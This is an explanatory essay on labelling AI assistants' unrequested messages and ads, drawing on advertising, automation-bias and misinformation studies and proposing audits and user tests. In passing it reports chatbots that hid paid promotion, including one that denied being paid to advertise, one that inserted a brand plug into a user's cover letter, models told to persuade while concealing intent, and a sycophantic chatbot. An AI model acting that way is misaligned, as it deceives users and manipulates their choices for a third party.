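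Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw links to the training sites Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only four clicked it. The paper's introduction describes this half as people who didn't notice "any ads", which seems to overstate the result, since it concerned only the link.

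With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads, partly because they mistook product links for references. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every questionnaire measure, and participants found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. They still rated it as more helpful and credible than the ad-free version. Because the groups were small, the safest conclusion is that the label made people warier of the ads, not that ads or labels have a fixed effect on trust.

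About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Users will evidently ask about ads in the conversation, so the assistant needs to answer from stored data about the ad. Another participant found a plug for the design service Canva in a cover letter the chatbot had written for them. An employer would have seen no "Sponsored" link and read the plug as the applicant's own words. Advertising should never go into text that the user will send under their own name.

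Newspapers faced the problem of disguised ads earlier, with *native advertising*, which is paid material made to look like the articles around it. In *Going Native* (2015), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people an online article that promoted a fictitious company. They varied the label's wording and whether it appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Of 242 readers, 17 (7%) recognised the article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Readers were seven times as likely to recognise it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by". The exact ratio is unreliable because so few readers recognised the article as advertising.

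In a second experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, 40% looked at a label at the top of the page, 90% at one in the middle and 60% at one at the bottom, though only 17% of readers identified the article as an ad. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports a later study by Wojdynski and Michelle Amazeen, in which fewer than one in ten readers recognised a labelled native ad. These results favour plain words where the user is already reading rather than a small link in a corner, though a chat answer differs from a news page.

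### When the model argues for the product

A label on a product may also miss the part of the answer that persuades people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without the participants' knowledge, so random choices would have favored a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The chat versions ran on one of five leading models.

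A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero. The table shows the average score for everyone in the group.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
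| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving sponsored books to the front made little difference, whereas the model's arguments for them nearly tripled the rate at which participants chose them, compared with search. The drop of 5.7 points with labels and a warning wasn't statistically significant, so the labels may have helped a little or not at all. When participants later learned which books were sponsored, the share who chose to keep their book over a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels. One possible reason is that "Sponsored" identified the book but didn't make clear that the friendly advice about it was also promotion.

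A political experiment suggests that disclosing a chatbot's purpose can reduce its influence more than a simple label does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would persuade them and that its instructions told it to conceal its goal. This group read all of that information together, so it is unclear which part mattered, and buying a book differs from judging a policy. Still, "This hotel pays us, and we told the assistant to recommend it" would probably make users more careful than "Sponsored" would.

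Fuller labels don't always work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on a chatbot that told 2,610 participants their actions were justified. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence. Keeping paid persuasion out of the answer is therefore safer than relying on a label to counteract it.

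Software could look for the ads instead. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) examines detectors for ads that a model blends into an answer, and simulates advertisers who change their style to escape detection. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that detectors can find inserted ad text with high accuracy, but the evidence doesn't cover subtler framing or steering. Detectors may help outside auditors, but the company running the assistant shouldn't need them, because it can record which items are sponsored before the model writes anything.

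### What advertising law requires

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to make each ad recognisable as an ad, clearly and in real time. Users must also be able to see on whose behalf the ad appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main criteria used to show it to them. These requirements would suit ads in a chat thread, but the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and an assistant's private answer fits that definition poorly. The Act also covers only ads that the platform is paid to promote. If Google and OpenAI described their arrangements accurately, neither the Disney promotion nor the Peloton suggestion would have qualified as an ad.

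The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders more generally. It treats failing to identify a message's commercial purpose as misleading if the purpose isn't apparent from the context and the omission is likely to change a consumer's purchasing decision. A paid hotel recommendation in the assistant's own voice could easily meet that description.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Its December 2015 guide, *Native Advertising: A Guide for Businesses*, explains that an ad's format can make it deceptive even if every claim in it is true. The guide says advertisers should label such ads in plain language, such as "Ad" or "Advertisement", close to where people will look first. It warns that "Promoted" is ambiguous and that "Presented by" may suggest that a sponsor only funded the content. In a 2023 post about AI, *The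 Luring Test*, FTC staff added that people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The guide and the post explain how the FTC or its staff interpret the law, but aren't themselves binding.

None of this requires an assistant to mark a warning, a related fact or an unpaid offer of help, so the designer decides whether to mark them.

### One answer, sentence by sentence

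The traveller asks, "Would the Aurora suit my mother? She can't manage stairs." Suppose that the assistant's maker earns a commission on bookings at the Aurora and that Tejo Cover pays for promotion. A careless assistant might answer with the six sentences in this table.

| Sentence | Does the question cover it? | Whom does it serve? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the Aurora has a lift to every floor." | Yes | The user. It would be there without the commission. | Keep, unmarked |
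| "The lift is out of service on 12 March, your first night." | Yes, since she can't use the stairs | The user | Keep, unmarked, and move it into the first sentence |
| "It also goes up to the roof terrace." | Not quite | The user | Keep, but show that it is extra |
| "No hotel in Lisbon is better for older guests." | Yes | The hotel and the assistant's maker. The assistant hasn't compared every hotel. | Cut |
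| "Travellers over 70 should get cover from Tejo Cover." | No | The insurer | Move it below the answer, as an ad |
| "Shall I check the other hotels for step-free entrances?" | No, but it continues the task | Mainly the user | Keep, as the only offer |

The revised answer puts the problem first:

> The Aurora has a lift to every floor, but it's out of service on 12 March, your first night. Your mother would need a step-free room on the ground floor that night, and I haven't checked whether the hotel has one. You didn't ask about this, but the lift also goes to the roof terrace. I can check the other hotels for step-free entrances if you like.

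Below a horizontal rule, the app adds two items of its own:

> **Booking link:** We earn a commission if you book the Aurora here.
>
> **Advertisement from Tejo Cover:** The company sells travel insurance for people over 70 and paid for this ad.

The model writes nothing below the rule. If the user copies the answer into an email to their mother, the advertising stays behind.

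## What marking does to trust and automation bias

The advertisement for Tejo Cover now appears below a horizontal rule, and the message about the internet bill is labeled "Not a reply". Both marks give the user accurate information, but they won't necessarily lead the user to act more sensibly. People can read a label and ignore it, or take it as a sign that the assistant is keeping watch and they don't need to.

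Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as behaviour and note that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. A label could therefore lower the trust users report in a questionnaire without making them check anything.

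### Three accounts of an unmarked message

Suppose the assistant mistakes a one-off installation fee for a price rise and advises the user to change provider. There are three plausible accounts of how the user would respond and what a mark would change.

According to the *borrowed credit* account, the user takes the message for a reply and assumes the assistant worked on something they had asked, so they check it less than they would advice they knew was unsolicited. A mark removes this assumption, so fewer people change provider by mistake.

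On the *easy rejection* account, marking an unrequested message makes little difference because users already find such messages easy to dismiss. They put no effort into asking and lose nothing by ignoring the message. Someone who has spent five minutes writing a prompt may feel they ought to use the result, but nobody feels that way about a message they didn't ask for.

According to the *false all-clear* account, users who get clearly marked alerts learn that the assistant sends one when a bill rises, so they check those alerts and stop opening their bills in months when no alert arrives.

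| Account | Effect of a mark on commission errors | Effect of a mark on omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credit | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| Easy rejection | Little change | Little change |
| False all-clear | Fewer | More |

More than one account may be right, since the same person might dismiss a suggestion about a story but believe a warning about a bill.

The evidence for all three accounts is indirect. None of the experiments that come closest to testing these predictions compared the same proactive message, sent at the same moment, with and without a mark. They varied other things, such as whether help came, when it came or who asked for it. Codellaborator added several signs of the assistant's presence together, and the advertising experiments varied labels on promotional material inside replies or search results.

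### Wrong advice in a panel of its own

The best-known measurement of both errors comes from a flight simulator experiment. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew with and without an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The experiment is more than 25 years old and used a simple monitoring program, so it provides a foundation but can't establish how people treat current AI.

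Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, and told them the other instruments were always accurate.

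The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events in the eight flights and gave the wrong recommendation for another six. The table shows the average number per student.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
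| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students followed the aid's six wrong recommendations 65% of the time, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

On average, these students guessed that the aid's recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it even though they underrated it, so a drop in trust is poor evidence that people have started to check. The students were also busy with the joystick, whereas a user reading about a bill at home has more time to look it up, though they may not feel like it.

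The aid's announcements had a quarter of the screen to themselves, and nobody could have mistaken them for replies because the students had no way to ask a question. A separate panel is one of the clearest marks available, yet the students still acted on wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't refute the borrowed credit account, because the study had no unmarked version for comparison, and errors might have been even more common without the panel. But adding a label probably won't eliminate commission errors.

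A recent experiment with chatbots suggests the same thing. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot beside it. The chatbot's answer appeared before the participant had typed anything, and half the answers each person got were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

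People still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. If people treat proactive messages the same way, a label will mostly affect those who check only when something gives them a reason. It may not affect people who never check, even though they most need to.

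Yazan and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot with a warm conversational style, and they agreed with wrong answers more often than participants who had a neutral chatbot. If an assistant writes "Good news!" above a price it hasn't verified, its tone may therefore reduce some of the benefit of its label.

An unmarked message could borrow considerable credit, judging by how people respond to ordinary answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify what users wrote after 368,644 checkable answers in real conversations. Users questioned or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time and otherwise carried on. The true rate of checking may be higher, because a user who looks something up elsewhere leaves no trace in the chat, and people who stopped replying aren't in the data. If the borrowed credit account is right, users would question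 an unmarked proactive message about as rarely as they question a reply, and a marked one more often. The data don't separate proactive messages from replies, so we can't use them to test this.

### Suggestions that cost nothing to ignore

The idea behind easy rejection comes from AToM CoWriter, the story-writing app whose proactive and requested suggestions looked alike. In their first experiment, Yoshida and colleagues had 11 engineers each write two short stories, in sessions of 20 to 25 minutes. The engineers wrote one story with the proactive suggestions, the Help button and a chat box, and the other with only the chat box.

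The engineers rated their own expressiveness significantly higher with the suggestions, and their sense of owning the story did not fall significantly. The ownership result is weak evidence because, with 11 people, a standard paired test would usually detect only a drop of about nine-tenths of a standard deviation or more, so a moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment also compared suggestions with ordinary prompting, and did not compare suggestions the writer had requested with ones that arrived unasked.

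Yoshida and colleagues offer two explanations for the result but tested neither. One is that writers often couldn't tell which suggestions they had asked for. The other is that writers who hadn't laboured over a prompt felt free to discard the suggestions, which strengthened their sense of control. If the first explanation is right, a mark might weaken writers' sense of ownership by showing them which suggestions they hadn't asked for. If the second is right, a mark should do no harm, and might even help by reminding writers that they are free to reject the suggestion. One engineer's comment fits the second explanation. The engineer still recognised the story as their own because they had accepted, chosen and fixed the text.

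The second experiment, with ten engineers, compared two ways of choosing suggestions. The engineers opened 20.5% of the suggestions placed in their text when the app took account of their typing and cursor movements, and 7.4% when it used only the draft. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With both methods, the engineers left most of these suggestions unopened, which shows that the suggestions were easy to ignore. But they could not judge advice they hadn't read, so this would protect users from bad advice only if they also rejected it easily after reading it.

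In a larger study, *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 65 students worked on Python tasks for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions.

| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changed code | 12.1% | 80% |
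| More suggestions, with shorter waits | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. They don't isolate the effect of unprompted messages, because the proactive versions, unlike the ordinary chat assistant, could also read the student's code. One student said they preferred the proactive assistant for this reason.

Every version also marked its proactive messages. A suggestion first appeared as a one-sentence summary that the student could expand, whereas a reply appeared in full. The experiment therefore shows that people can like and benefit from marked messages, but it can't show what the marking contributed.

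Students seemed to reject suggestions easily in the version that offered more of them. They opened an average of 9.5 suggestions per task and copied code from 2.1, compared with 6.4 opened and 3.1 copied in the version that offered fewer, though these differences weren't statistically significant. When students explained why they disliked suggestions, they called them irrelevant or distracting, and none mentioned whether they were correct. Chen and colleagues think the limited range of tasks may explain why correctness didn't come up, but it could also be because people reject suggestions for being unhelpful without checking whether the helpful-looking ones are right.

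Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ross and others, in which programmers copied code from chat answers they had requested more often than they accepted automatic completions. This fits the easy rejection account too, but the requested code may have been more useful, because a chat answer responds to a stated problem while an automatic completion guesses the next few lines.

The strongest evidence against relying on easy rejection comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only if they clicked, only after making their own choice, or only after a delay. Taken together, these three obstacles reduced how often people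 accepted wrong suggestions.

People who got the advice straight away were worse at resisting its mistakes than those who faced an obstacle first, which suggests that unrequested advice isn't easy to reject. The comparison grouped clicking to request the advice with the two other obstacles, so it doesn't establish how much asking contributed. Both groups also knew where the advice came from, so the experiment changed access to the advice but not its labelling.

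Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that prevented the most mistakes. Another drawback of waiting for people to ask is that few may do so. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies of online surveys, often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations. If an assistant showed its warning about a bill only when users pressed a button, the warning would mislead few people, mainly because few would read it.

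### When silence sounds like good news

In the flight simulator, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, so students with the aid evidently looked at them less when it gave no alert.

Yet the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, although Skitka and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that people without it performed better. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than the others where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. An assistant's average result would hide that harm, but judging it only by its failures would lead people to switch off something useful.

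In a follow-up the same group published in 2000, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which supports one part of the false all-clear account. People can apply a warning to advice they are reading, but it is much harder to make them suspicious when no message comes. Marks have the same limitation, because an app can't label an alert it failed to send.

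Liu and colleagues saw people begin to wait for help. Thirty-two participants answered general-knowledge questions while a system monitored their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with mental strain. The system used these signals to estimate when someone was struggling, then offered an explanation. In one round the researchers timed the offers to match the signals, in another they deliberately mistimed them, and in a third the system offered help at random.

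| Timing of the offers | Offers accepted | Correct answers | Rating of the system's good intentions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to signs of difficulty | 68% | 62% | 3.75 |
| Random | 44% | 55% | 3.41 |
| Deliberately mistimed | 39% | 51% | 3.08 |

Good timing made people more likely to accept help and to think well of the system. But in interviews, one participant described waiting for help that never appeared, another was frustrated by the same thing, and a third felt able to relax in one round because the AI would help anyway. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone waited or whether waiting made their answers worse, so these comments show that some people came to expect help, but not how common that was.

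Their expectations were often wrong. Even with the best timing, the system missed an average of 21% of the questions people said they needed help with. This is the situation the false all-clear account describes, in which an assistant that is right often enough to depend on is still sometimes silent when people need help.

None of this shows that a mark creates the expectation, since useful unmarked messages might do so just as well. But a label could plausibly strengthen the expectation by making scattered remarks look like a service. Someone who sees "Bill alert" every few weeks may conclude that something checks all their bills, whereas the same messages without a label might seem like chance observations.

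A designer therefore has to count both errors. In an invented example, labels reduce the number of users per thousand who act on a wrong alert from 10 to 6 a year. Each of these errors costs $40, so the labels save $160. But they also raise the number who miss a real price increase from 5 to 8, at $60 each, which adds $180 in losses. A designer who measured only the first error would wrongly count the labels as a success.

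Telling such users to pay more attention is a weak remedy. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed omission errors with alerting systems, object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent the causes and steer organisations towards training, which addresses only some of them. It is fairly reasonable for someone to stop opening bills after two years of accurate alerts, but they lack information about what the assistant covers. An alert could end with "I only see bills that arrive by email", and a monthly message could list the accounts the assistant checked and those it couldn't reach. Users could then tell whether the assistant had checked an account and found no changes or hadn't checked it at all.

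### Help that feels like an intrusion

The three accounts mostly concern people who believe the assistant too readily. Unasked help can also put people off, even when it is good.

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had opened ChatGPT and asked for help with ideas. Others read that a message from ChatGPT had popped up, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this." Two other groups read the same stories with a colleague in place of ChatGPT.

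People found the unrequested help more threatening to their view of themselves as competent and independent than help they had asked for. The more threatened they felt, the less willing they were to accept the help or use it in future, and the less they expected it to improve their work. Even requested help was more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from a colleague.

In a second experiment, with 571 people, Harari and Amir compared requested help with a polite offer that waited for a yes and with help that ChatGPT gave automatically. Participants found both kinds of unrequested help more threatening than requested help, with no significant difference between the two. Horvitz's option of asking first still prevents unwanted actions, but it may not spare the user's feelings.

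These results fit earlier research on people helping people. Harari and Amir summarise studies in which unsolicited help was less likely to earn gratitude and made recipients feel threatened, especially when the helper had higher status. The usual explanation is that an unrequested offer implies the recipient can't manage alone. But all the participants in the ChatGPT experiments were imagining the situation, and they may have reacted differently to a real message that saved them an hour.

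Writers who used AToM CoWriter had mixed feelings about it. One called it "meddlesome" when it acted on its own, but liked knowing that it was thinking in the background. Another appreciated help with phrasing, but felt invaded by unrequested ideas about the story's theme. Just seeing the dot that announced a suggestion made some writers feel more time pressure. But 22 of Liu and colleagues' 32 participants preferred the system to take the initiative, and only three wanted more control. A general-knowledge quiz probably matters less to someone's self-respect than their own story or a client presentation.

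Companies can have an incentive to leave unasked messages unmarked, because a mark reminds users that they didn't ask, which may be what annoys them. A company could find that unmarked messages get more taps and fewer complaints and conclude that users prefer them, when many users haven't noticed that they didn't ask for them.

The wording can probably reduce the irritation without hiding the message's origin. "You don't have an alert for this bill" says what the message is about, while "Let me help you with this" implies that the user needs help. Harari and Amir's reasoning suggests that the first is safer, particularly for messages about the user's own work, but they didn't compare different wordings.

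### When only some messages have a mark

An app may mark most of its proactive messages and miss the rest, perhaps because one team hasn't adopted the label or because older messages have no trigger record. Research on false news gives a reason to doubt that marking only some messages is better than marking none.

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand examined what happens when a website puts warnings on only some false headlines. In one of their experiments, 1,568 people saw true and false headlines and decided which they would consider sharing. With no warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. Readers apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked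 the headline and found nothing wrong. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labeled some of the true headlines "true", so that a missing label no longer implied approval.

The same reasoning may apply to a chat thread, though this is an inference from another field. Pennycook and colleagues studied whether people believe headlines, whereas a mark on a proactive message shows who started the exchange.

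A short calculation shows how the mistake could arise even in a sensible reader. Let $q$ be the share of an assistant's messages that are proactive, and $m$ the share of those that the app marks. If replies never have a mark, the probability that an unmarked message is a reply is

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{1-q}{1-qm}.$$

Suppose 30% of the messages are proactive. With no marks, a message has a 70% chance of being a reply, so a careful user has some reason to wonder whether it is one. If the app marks two-thirds of the proactive messages, the chance that an unmarked message is a reply rises to 87.5%. The user is right to be more confident on average. But 10% of all messages are still proactive and unmarked, and the user now has less reason to question them than with no marks. A user who assumes that the app marks every proactive message won't question them at all.

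Partial marking still helps with the marked messages, so whether it does more good than harm depends on which messages the app misses. Missing dull reminders does little harm. But if the app misses the messages that look most like replies, such as the one about the Aurora's price drop, partial marking increases users' trust in the messages that least deserve it.

The best solution is to mark every proactive message from the day the label is introduced. If the app can't tell where an old message came from, labeling it "Origin not recorded" is better than leaving it unmarked. When other messages separate a reply from its question, the reply could also show the question, which would serve the same purpose as the "true" label in the headline experiment.

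Unrequested additions raise a similar problem. When a company puts paid material below a horizontal line, it implies that everything above the line is unpaid. If a paid recommendation appears in the answer anyway, the line makes it more convincing.

### Approving what an agent proposes

When a dot drafts a forgotten invoice, the user has to approve it before anything happens. This is a safeguard only if the user reads the invoice.

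There is less evidence on how people review an agent's proposed actions than on how they treat its answers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding tool, Claude Code, let it carry out all its actions without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible for code, which people can test and undo, but an invoice is hard to take back once the client has it.

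The flight simulator experiment is the nearest controlled comparison. The aid recommended actions, and students usually carried out even the bad ones, although the evidence against them was on the same screen. Users may likewise approve a bad action even when the approval screen shows the right details.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review. In Chen and colleagues' study, students could click "accept" or "delete" on each suggestion, and 69 of the 75 clicks (92%) were acceptances. But accepting a suggestion only added it to the chat, and students ignored many suggestions without clicking either button. An accepted suggestion also looked much like the student's own messages, so it lost its mark.

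If the borrowed credit account is right, a user who asked about unpaid invoices in the morning may later read "Your invoice is ready to send" as the end of a task they started. They may assume they specified the amount and barely check the draft. The approval request should therefore repeat where the proposal came from, for example "I found this unsent invoice in your files. You didn't ask me to send it", and show the recipient and the amount next to the approval button.

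For expensive or irreversible actions, the assistant could use one of the obstacles that Buçinca and colleagues tested and ask for the user's own judgement first. Before showing a draft invoice, it could ask how much the client agreed to pay, which the user can't answer by tapping "Approve", and then point out any difference. People would find this tiresome on every calendar entry, so it belongs on the few actions where a mistake would be worse than the annoyance of being asked.

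## Testing whether users can tell the difference

None of the experiments described so far compared the same proactive message with and without a mark, so a company has to test whether its own label works. The procedure here has four parts: an audit of the stored messages, a test of whether people know what they asked for, a test of whether they act more sensibly, and a repeat some weeks later. The audit comes first because it takes little effort and because the other results mean little if the app labels the wrong messages.

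### Auditing the logs

The audit compares each message's trigger record with the mark the app displayed and with the message's wording.

1. Draw a random sample, such as 300 proactive messages and 300 replies. Add a separate sample of messages that appeared within a minute of a user's question, when mix-ups are most likely.
2. Compare the record with the mark. Count unmarked proactive messages and marked replies separately, because they usually have different causes.
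3. Remove the marks and give the messages, with the conversation before them, to two readers who can't see the records. Each reader decides whether the message sounds like an answer. Count the proactive messages that either reader takes for a reply.
4. Check the record itself. Set up events on test accounts, such as a scheduled report that runs just after someone asks a question, and confirm that the software records what really happened.

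The last step matters because the app creates the mark from the record. If the record wrongly lists the user as the initiator, the mark will also be wrong but will still match the record.

A text search for openings such as "Sure" and "As you asked" will find the most obvious cases of unasked messages worded as replies, but only a reader will notice that "It's down to €140" sounds like an answer about the wrong hotel.

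If the auditors find no errors in 300 messages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the sample size. At that rate, an assistant that sends a million proactive messages a day would make about 10,000 errors a day.

### Asking people what they asked for

An audit can check whether a label appeared, but not whether anyone understood it. In the attribution test, participants use the assistant normally for a few days and receive both replies and proactive messages. The researchers then show them some of these messages and ask about each one, "Did you ask for this?" The answer choices should be "Yes, just before it arrived", "Yes, in an earlier instruction", "No" and "Not sure". If the only choices were yes and no, neither would be fully accurate for someone who had set up a price alert.

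Each participant should see marks on all their proactive messages or on none. According to An, mobile-health researchers randomise individual decision points. A company could use that method to study when to send a message, but using it to assign marks would be a mistake. Each user would see marks on only some messages, and this kind of partial marking made unlabelled headlines more believable.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) provides a good template for the questions. In the study, 184 people thought of ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. About a week later, they saw 60 sentences, 20 of which were new to them. For each one, they first said whether they remembered working on it, and only then whether AI had helped. They claimed to remember about a quarter of the new sentences. An attribution test should therefore include some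 messages the assistant never sent and ask about memory first. Otherwise it will count guesses about forgotten messages as beliefs about whether the user asked for them.

People had most trouble identifying the source of an idea when the chatbot supplied it and they wrote the sentence themselves. Their estimated chance of being correct was then 38%, compared with 92% when they had done both steps alone. These results concern who thought of an idea, not who started an exchange, but they are a good reason to include in the test proactive messages that the participant went on to discuss. Someone who has asked three follow-up questions about the Aurora may well remember the whole conversation as their own idea.

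Participants will look harder for labels if they know what the test is about. Tang and colleagues told people in their advertising experiment that they were assessing the chatbot's "personality", and didn't mention ads until late in the questionnaire. Afterwards the researchers explained the deception and let participants withdraw with full pay. Zindulka and colleagues asked participants to guess the study's purpose before the memory questions, which is an easy way to see who had worked it out.

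The researchers also have to decide whether to show the mark during the test. Showing only the text tests what people noticed and remembered, while showing the original thread tests whether someone scrolling back can work out what happened. The two results may differ a lot, so it is better to report them separately.

### An invented result

Suppose a company gives 200 users a design that doesn't mark proactive messages and another 200 a design that does. Each user receives one proactive message about a hotel price and later sees its text again. All the figures here are invented. In the unmarked group, 76 users (38%) take the message for a reply, compared with 24 (12%) in the marked group, a difference of 26 percentage points.

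To see how far chance might have affected this, the company calculates the standard error of the difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{200} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.041$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives $0.26 \pm 0.081$, or about 18 to 34 points. The mark very probably made the mistake less common, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. The formula assumes the answers are independent, which is reasonable with one message per user. If each user judged ten messages, each user's answers would tend to be similar, and the formula would give an interval that is too narrow.

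The drop from 38% to 12% might also have happened because the labels made users suspicious of every message, so that they now deny having asked for real replies too. The company can only find this out by testing replies as well.

Researchers use *signal detection* to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. Here a *hit* is a proactive message that the user correctly says they didn't ask for, and a *false alarm* is a reply that the user wrongly says they didn't ask for. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate, then

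$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ ("d-prime") of 0 means users can't tell the two kinds of message apart, and a higher value means they can do so more reliably. Suppose each user in the example also judged one reply, and nobody answered "Not sure".

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
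|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 62% | 10% | 1.59 |
| Marked, and users still recognise replies | 88% | 10% | 2.46 |
| Marked, and users suspect everything | 88% | 34% | 1.59 |

In the last row, the mark has lowered the amount of evidence users need before they say "I didn't ask for this", but it has not helped them tell which messages they asked for. A second measure, the criterion $c = -0.5[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)]$, reflects this change, falling from 0.49 in the first row to −0.38 in the last.

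This has happened with *Bad News*, a game meant to teach players how misinformation works. One early experiment showed players both true and false tweets, but its report left out the results for the true ones. Other researchers reanalysed the data from that experiment and four more, and found that the game had made people more inclined to call any tweet false, but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a similar pattern in new data.

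Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles with different kinds of AI help or none. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations accepted an answer on less evidence than people without AI.

The formula doesn't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, which often happens when one person judges only a few messages. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and does the same for false alarms. A user who recognises all ten proactive messages then scores 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The study also reports "not sure" answers separately. This makes sense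 when testing labels too, because a label that turns wrong answers into uncertain ones has helped less than one that turns them into right ones.

### Planting errors

Even a large rise in $d'$ doesn't prove that users rely on the assistant more sensibly. People can know where advice came from and still follow it when it is wrong, as the students in the flight simulator did.

The third part of the procedure therefore includes deliberate errors. Participants manage a simulated household account, so they lose no real money if they make a mistake, and they can open every bill. The assistant claims that the internet bill has gone up by $13 a month, when the extra $13 is a one-off installation fee. Some participants get this claim as a reply, some as a marked proactive message and some as an unmarked one. Other participants get a correct claim in the same three forms, because a test with only wrong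 advice would favour a design that made people ignore everything.

The researchers should tell everyone in the reply group to ask about the bill. If participants could choose, those who asked might differ from those who didn't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has this problem. In one experiment, participants could request AI advice. In the next, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically. The advice made people much less willing to say "I don't know" in both, but these were separate studies, so they don't provide a randomised comparison between requested and unrequested advice. The results do suggest letting participants leave a decision open.

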